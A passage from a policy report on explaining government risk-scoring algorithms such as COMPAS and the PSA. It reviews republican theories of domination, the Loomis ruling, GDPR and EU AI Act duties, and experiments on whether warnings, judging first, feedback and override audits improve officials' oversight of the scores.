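A system-level justification would do little for a mother whose file contains another woman's arrest. The table compares three kinds of fault.

| Fault | List of the person's own entries | System-level justification |
|---|---|---|
| False entry in one file | Can expose it | Unlikely to expose it |
| Faulty rule applied to everyone | May show an odd result without its cause | Can expose it |
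| Accurate prediction of the wrong thing | Unlikely to expose it | Can expose it |

Australia's "Robodebt" system shows how general information can also help individuals. It looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for only six months of the year would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The system could then demand repayment of benefits she had rightly claimed while out of work. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their own case. Mercedes did need an explanation of his own case, since nobody could have found his false entry by studying the points table.

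Pamuk intends her proposal to supplement court challenges, so the fact that individuals also need other protections is not an objection to it. A more serious difficulty is that few voters ever face a child protection investigation, and most might happily accept a tool that burdens those who do. This is why Pettit requires that individuals and groups be able to contest decisions. Without that protection, a public justification could make a tool more popular while leaving the affected families as dominated as before.

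### Replacing officials with rules

Sparks and Jayaram argue, by contrast, that automation can free people from domination by officials. They give the example of police searches based on "reasonable suspicion". The standard is so vague that courts often defer to the officer, which leaves the person on the street dependent on the officer's judgement. An automated system, they argue, has no will of its own and applies the same rules to everyone, whether or not they show it respect.

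Sparks and Jayaram respond to the objection that the system carries out its designer's will by arguing that general rules set in advance are still better than a fresh decision by an official in each case, because people can plan around them. They also acknowledge that automation reduces domination only if the people's representatives authorise the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone can accept. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, notes that even Sparks and Jayaram recognise that algorithms could make domination worse.

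Other republicans deny that domination requires a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram cite Dorothea Gädeke, who argues that laws and institutions can dominate people by giving them a lower status. If she is right, removing the official's discretion may not help, because a tool that treats poor families as suspects could dominate them even if no individual has power over their cases.

Sparks and Jayaram are also uneasy about their own conclusion. A prisoner can blame a judge, and the judge may feel that blame, but it makes no sense to resent a machine. They suggest that this ability to judge the people who judge us may be a necessary part of living as equals.

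Their argument does not easily apply to the tools in this report, which advise officials and leave them to decide. A judge can choose whether to cite the score or override it, so the defendant still depends on her will. An explanation that encourages overrides gives her more discretion, which Sparks and Jayaram would consider a drawback. Yet Mercedes's release began with such an override. Under Pettit's conditions, that judge's discretion was not completely uncontrolled, because a higher court reviewed his reasons.

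### Which premises evidence can test

Several of these arguments rely on claims about how people behave. Pamuk assumes that people will change their behaviour because of an explanation they cannot check. The Dutch police experiments give her some indirect support, because explanations made people more likely to follow advice, but those experiments did not use counterfactuals. The American judges who saw counterfactuals ended up ignoring them, but they had nothing personal at stake.

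Her claim that technical explanations mainly help experts has mixed support. Lay people struggled even with simple models in Bell and colleagues' study, but benefited from an interactive explanation in Cheng, Wang and colleagues' study. Neither study measured whether experts gained power over anyone. For system-level justifications, the British grades are a single case with an obvious rival explanation.

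Vredenburgh's argument depends on explanations helping people contest decisions. Robodebt suggests that they can, but the experiments on citizens did not test this. Sparks and Jayaram's argument depends on automation reducing officials' discretion in practice. The frequent overrides in Allegheny show that advisory tools reduce that discretion only to a limited extent.

Pamuk also predicts that people will experience a counterfactual as dominating if they can't tell how the agency chose it. Researchers could test this by asking parents or jobseekers who had received one. If most of them welcomed the advice, her prediction would be wrong, but a republican could still object to the agency's power. Pettit would say that a slave who is fond of a kind master is still dominated.

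## Legal duties to explain, and tests of other safeguards

Mercedes's lawyer could challenge the pending-charge entry because the PSA's rules require every report to list all nine factors. With other tools, what a judge or a defendant sees depends on the law. Some laws require information for the official who uses a score, and others for the person scored. Researchers have tested several of the safeguards these laws rely on, mostly with lay people.

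### Written warnings in Wisconsin

A Wisconsin judge refused Eric Loomis probation because of the seriousness of his crime, his record under supervision and the COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis appealed, partly because the scoring formula was a trade secret and he could not check the scores' accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, his COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often he had returned to custody while on parole. Loomis could check these answers and argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate.

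Loomis could therefore have found a false entry like the one in Mercedes's case, but he could not have told whether a weight was badly chosen or which of the 21 answers mattered most.

The court did restrict the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe. Any pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must state these limits and give the judge five warnings:

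- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
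- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Judges can easily do this in almost any case by citing the offence and the criminal record. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but people often misjudge what influenced them. One concurring justice stressed that judges may consider a score but not rely on it, though a court record will rarely show which a judge did.

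Another concurring justice wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She recalled that the Supreme Court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

### What European data protection law gives the person scored

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, express their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

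The word "solely" seems to exclude tools that only advise an official. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that exclusion in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign the refusal.

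It is less clear how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to public offices, because the case concerned a private score and private contracts. Counsellors who change the computer's result in fewer than one case in 100, as in Poland, arguably draw strongly on it. An agency whose staff reject a third of the tool's firmest recommendations would have a better defence. Override rates could therefore become legal evidence, and an agency could improve its legal position by encouraging overrides, whether or not they were sound. Police, prosecutors and prisons follow a separate EU directive when they handle criminal matters, so a Catalan prisoner could not simply cite the SCHUFA ruling against RisCanvi.

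The court considered what the person must learn in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the company disclosed nothing more and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she needed:

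- her own data
- the formula
- the value that the company had assigned her for each factor
- the ranges of data that receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

The expert's first four items would fit on a page for a points table such as the PSA's, but for a model with 95 inputs they might be useless to anyone without training. The CJEU chose a different standard. It entitles people to an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also let the person understand and challenge the decision.

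A bare formula does not meet this standard. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The company could still choose which change to mention, so Pamuk's objection applies to a method that the EU's highest court has approved. The words "actually applied" may offer some protection, since they seem to rule out Rudin's example of an explanation that only imitates the model, although the court did not decide that point.

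Trade secrecy also has less force here than it had in Wisconsin. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming a secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. But CK waited more than five years after her first court victory for this ruling. A jobseeker who loses a training place, or a parent under investigation, usually needs a correction within weeks.

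### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes separate duties toward officials and toward the people they assess. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the agency to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

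Article 86 gives a person the right to ask an agency for clear and meaningful explanations if the agency bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it applies even when an official makes the final decision, as is usual.

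| Rule | Who must provide it | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* warnings | Whoever prepares the pre-sentence report | Judge | Limits on use and five general cautions |
| *Loomis* duty to give reasons | Judge | Defendant and higher courts | Factors other than the score that support the sentence |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Agency | Instructions and help in interpreting outputs |
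| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Official who oversees the system | Means to understand, question and override it |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation that controls the data | Person scored | Logic of the automated decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Agency | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Those uses include some police assessments of a person's risk of offending and some decisions about essential public benefits. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the same definition of high risk, so a claim under it before December 2027 would be open to dispute.

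None of these rules requires anyone to show that officials make better decisions with the information. An agency could satisfy Article 14 with a good manual and a training session while its staff kept following wrong scores. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) fears in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems* that guarantees of explainability and oversight will remain formal unless people can properly examine a system's output. She is writing about text-generating systems used by lawyers, but risk scores have the same problem.

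### Whether warnings change decisions

The Wisconsin court expected its warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, reports the law professor Danielle Citron's objection that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

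*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 American lay people with jury experience. The participants decided whether to grant bail in 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Plainer language made no real difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate such predictions are.

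Engel and Grgić-Hlača then gave participants feedback and paid them for matching the true outcomes, which had a small and statistically weak effect. Adding strong graphical warnings made participants follow the advice less. Unfortunately, they became less willing to follow it when it was closer to the truth.

Even a warning that reduced reliance equally on correct and incorrect scores could do harm, because it would not help an official choose which scores to reject. Suppose an official and a tool disagree 100 times and the tool is right 60 of those times. If she follows it in 80 cases chosen at random, she makes 56 correct decisions on average. If a warning persuades her to follow it in only 60, again at random, she makes 52.

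A smaller online experiment used only the sentence about minority offenders from the court's warning. People who saw COMPAS scores with that sentence predicted reoffending correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for people who saw the scores alone. With 75 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. When asked how they had used the scores, participants did not mention the warning.

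Warnings are easy to add and may still help a defence lawyer argue against a score. But neither experiment tested judges, who see the same warnings repeatedly and may learn from them or stop reading them. The results also give little reason to expect that Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias will help much, and awareness would help even less against conformity.

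### Judging the case before seeing the score

If officials write down their own judgement first, the score cannot influence that judgement. Scores did influence judgements in a second part of the small online experiment, in which researchers lowered COMPAS scores by three points for one group and raised them by three for another, within the limits of the scale. The first group rated the same defendants' risk at 3.88 on average and the second at 5.96. This shows that people used the scores, but not that seeing them first distorted their judgement, because anyone who thought the scores were informative should have responded to them.

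Judging a case before seeing the tool's answer brought little or no gain in accuracy in the two experiments that compared this with seeing the answer first. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants' yes-or-no answers differed from the tool's in 34.6% of cases in both groups.

The extra time was modest. People who judged first took 14.9 minutes over their 40 cases instead of 11.4, or about eight extra seconds for each of the 25 cases they judged twice. A caseworker with a thick file would need longer. People who judged first also thought they had revised their risk estimates in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the others. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that recording a first answer made them more aware of the tool's influence.

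That record may be the best reason to adopt the practice, because an agency can use it to tell whether an official agreed with the score or simply deferred to it. Court files rarely show the difference. Officials might resent the practice, though, or enter a careless first answer if managers use the record to judge them.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Asking for a first judgement is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes the user think before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several forms in an online experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation.

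Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an agency that let staff choose their own screen would probably end up with one of the less effective designs. Requiring everyone to use the same design could help some officials much more than others, because the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants could also work out the task's answers from knowledge about food, whereas a judge cannot work out by thinking further whether a particular defendant will return to court. Designs that force further thought seem more promising for the parts of a file that an official can check, such as the entries used to calculate the score.

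The system could also give advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested this in a large online experiment and found that it improved decisions more than advice given on a fixed basis. To do this, the system needs a good model of where each person goes wrong. An official might also take the absence of advice as approval of her judgement, and a defendant could reasonably ask why the judge saw a score in his case but not in the next one.

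### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). His "evaluative AI" offers evidence for and against each option and makes no recommendation. A child welfare screener, for example, might see recent injuries listed as reasons to investigate and a supportive relative as a reason not to. She would have no score to defer to or label to override. Miller's paper does not test the idea in an experiment.

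Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested a less radical design that kept the recommendation but put the evidence beside it. Their 208 online participants each assessed eight factual claims, with five minutes for each. They saw an AI system's verdict and its level of certainty, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

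Participants found the documents more useful than anything else on the screen, whether the system was right or wrong. But those who also received a written explanation used the documents less. They returned to the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, but this helps only if people can recognise a flawed explanation. The lower use of documents supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' fear that staff given a neat summary might stop reading the record.

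How easily people can reach the evidence seems to affect whether they check it. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own design, the documents opened in the same window. An agency could likewise show the original record of each missed court date beside the score, which would help an official find a false entry with little extra effort.

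### Showing uncertainty

Warren and colleagues gave some participants explanations of why the system was uncertain, such as a conflict between its two documents. They cite earlier work in which a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance on a language model. In the experiment with Chinese medical students, showing the model's top two answers also protected correct judgements when the model was wrong, but written explanations removed much of that benefit.

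A risk score of 50% may be a well-supported estimate that half of a group will be arrested again, or it may rest on so few similar cases that it could easily have been 30%. An official who sees "50%" cannot tell which. To show the second kind of uncertainty, a display could tell staff how many of Singh and Castillo's 78 equally accurate points tables would flag a particular prisoner. If 40 of the 78 did, the label would deserve little weight, but agreement among all 78 would not prove it right, because the developers built all the tables from the same records. Such a display would still need a test with prison staff.

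### Learning from outcomes

People cannot learn when to trust a tool if they never find out how cases turned out. Fogliato and colleagues told participants the true outcome after each of the first 14 cases and then stopped. Participants' estimates of their own accuracy matched their actual accuracy only while they received feedback. Fogliato and colleagues also describe research by Jung and colleagues (2020), in which lay people performed about as well as COMPAS under some conditions but considerably worse without feedback.

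Feedback probably helps partly because people learn from it how common the bad outcome is. They do not necessarily learn which scores to doubt. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, feedback combined with payment for accuracy barely changed how people used the advice. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi studied bail decisions in a similar way in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*. Fogliato and colleagues report that the order of cases in that study did not affect reliance, even when participants learned the outcomes.

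Feedback would work fairly well in an employment service, which can check a year later whether each person has work, although any help it gave will have affected the result. It would work less well in a bail court, because judges hear about mistaken releases but never about mistaken detentions. A judge who was simply told the outcomes might become harsher without becoming more accurate.

Training without outcomes did not help the four judges to whom Yacoby and colleagues gave a presentation on counterfactuals.

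### Auditing overrides

An agency can also check whether past overrides improved on the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides by American bail judges. Because outcomes are missing for people kept in jail, they compared judges who had similar cases. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make better use of information that it lacked.

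This is some of the best evidence on any safeguard because it concerns real decisions by officials, although it tests the overrides and not the effect of auditing them. A single average would be misleading, because most judges made overrides badly but some made them well. Banning overrides would lose the good judges' corrections, and only praising those judges would leave the others' mistakes in place.

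An audit of one official needs about 195 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone whose overrides are right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases. At that rate, an official would have to make nearly 2,000 decisions to produce enough overrides for the audit.

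The audit should also sample cases in which officials agreed with the score, because over-reliance occurs in those cases. Officials would need to record whether they doubted the prediction or gave more weight to something else. If managers use the results to punish staff, staff may override the score less often, or resist quietly in the way Brayne and Christin observed.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

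Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks governments put too much faith in the official who makes the final decision. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what these policies require.

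His second argument is that under such policies, a government may adopt a tool that would be unacceptable on its own because an official will supposedly catch its mistakes. If the official can't, the policy makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts the blame from those who bought and built it to the official who failed to correct it.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the state had not validated COMPAS for its own population, but allowed judges to use the tool, partly because it expected them to exercise discretion. Five years later, Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that the warnings meant to guide that discretion did not change lay people's decisions.

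Two studies show that human oversight sometimes works. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners in Allegheny County often overrode scores that a software fault had distorted, and the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study improved the algorithm's results. But an agency cannot assume the same result if its staff cannot read the tool's records or have always worked with a score.

They are a weaker answer to Green's second argument, since the overrides in Allegheny did not reveal the underlying fault. An official can protect some people from a bad tool while her presence helps keep it in use. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adoption. He does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide without people.

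### What an agency should test before adoption

An agency that wants a tool with explanations should first compare it with the alternatives, including the score without an explanation, the agency's existing practice, and an interpretable model if one predicts about as well. The officials who will use the tool should take part. They can work on copies of old files with known outcomes, so that no mistake affects a real person.

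| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Do explanations expose bad data? | Put false entries into some copied files and count how many officials find them |
| Do they reduce over-reliance without raising under-reliance? | Choose at random who sees explanations, and report how often each group follows right and wrong scores |
| Do officials act on their doubts? | Ask for a private estimate of the risk, and vary whether a supervisor will see any override |
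| Do errors fall unequally? | Compare both kinds of error between groups of people scored |

The third test shows whether officials follow a wrong score because the explanation failed or because they are conforming. If they recognise the error in private but follow the score when a supervisor is watching, a better chart will not help, and the agency should change its rules on approval and blame.

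Each group in these tests needs 385 decisions on wrong scores, as calculated earlier. If the tool is wrong in 30% of cases, each group must make nearly 1,300 decisions to reach that number. Several small agencies could share the work. Agencies should assign explanations to individual officials, not to whole offices, to avoid the main weakness of the trial in European job centres.

Old files lack outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail, and officials who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. The agency should therefore continue the comparison for a limited period after it introduces the tool, with someone outside the agency checking a sample of scores against the records. During that period it could also run the trial of corrections proposed earlier, with explanations for a random half of the people scored. Before starting, it should state publicly which results would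 lead it to withdraw the explanations or the tool, because once it has paid for a system it will look for reasons to keep it.
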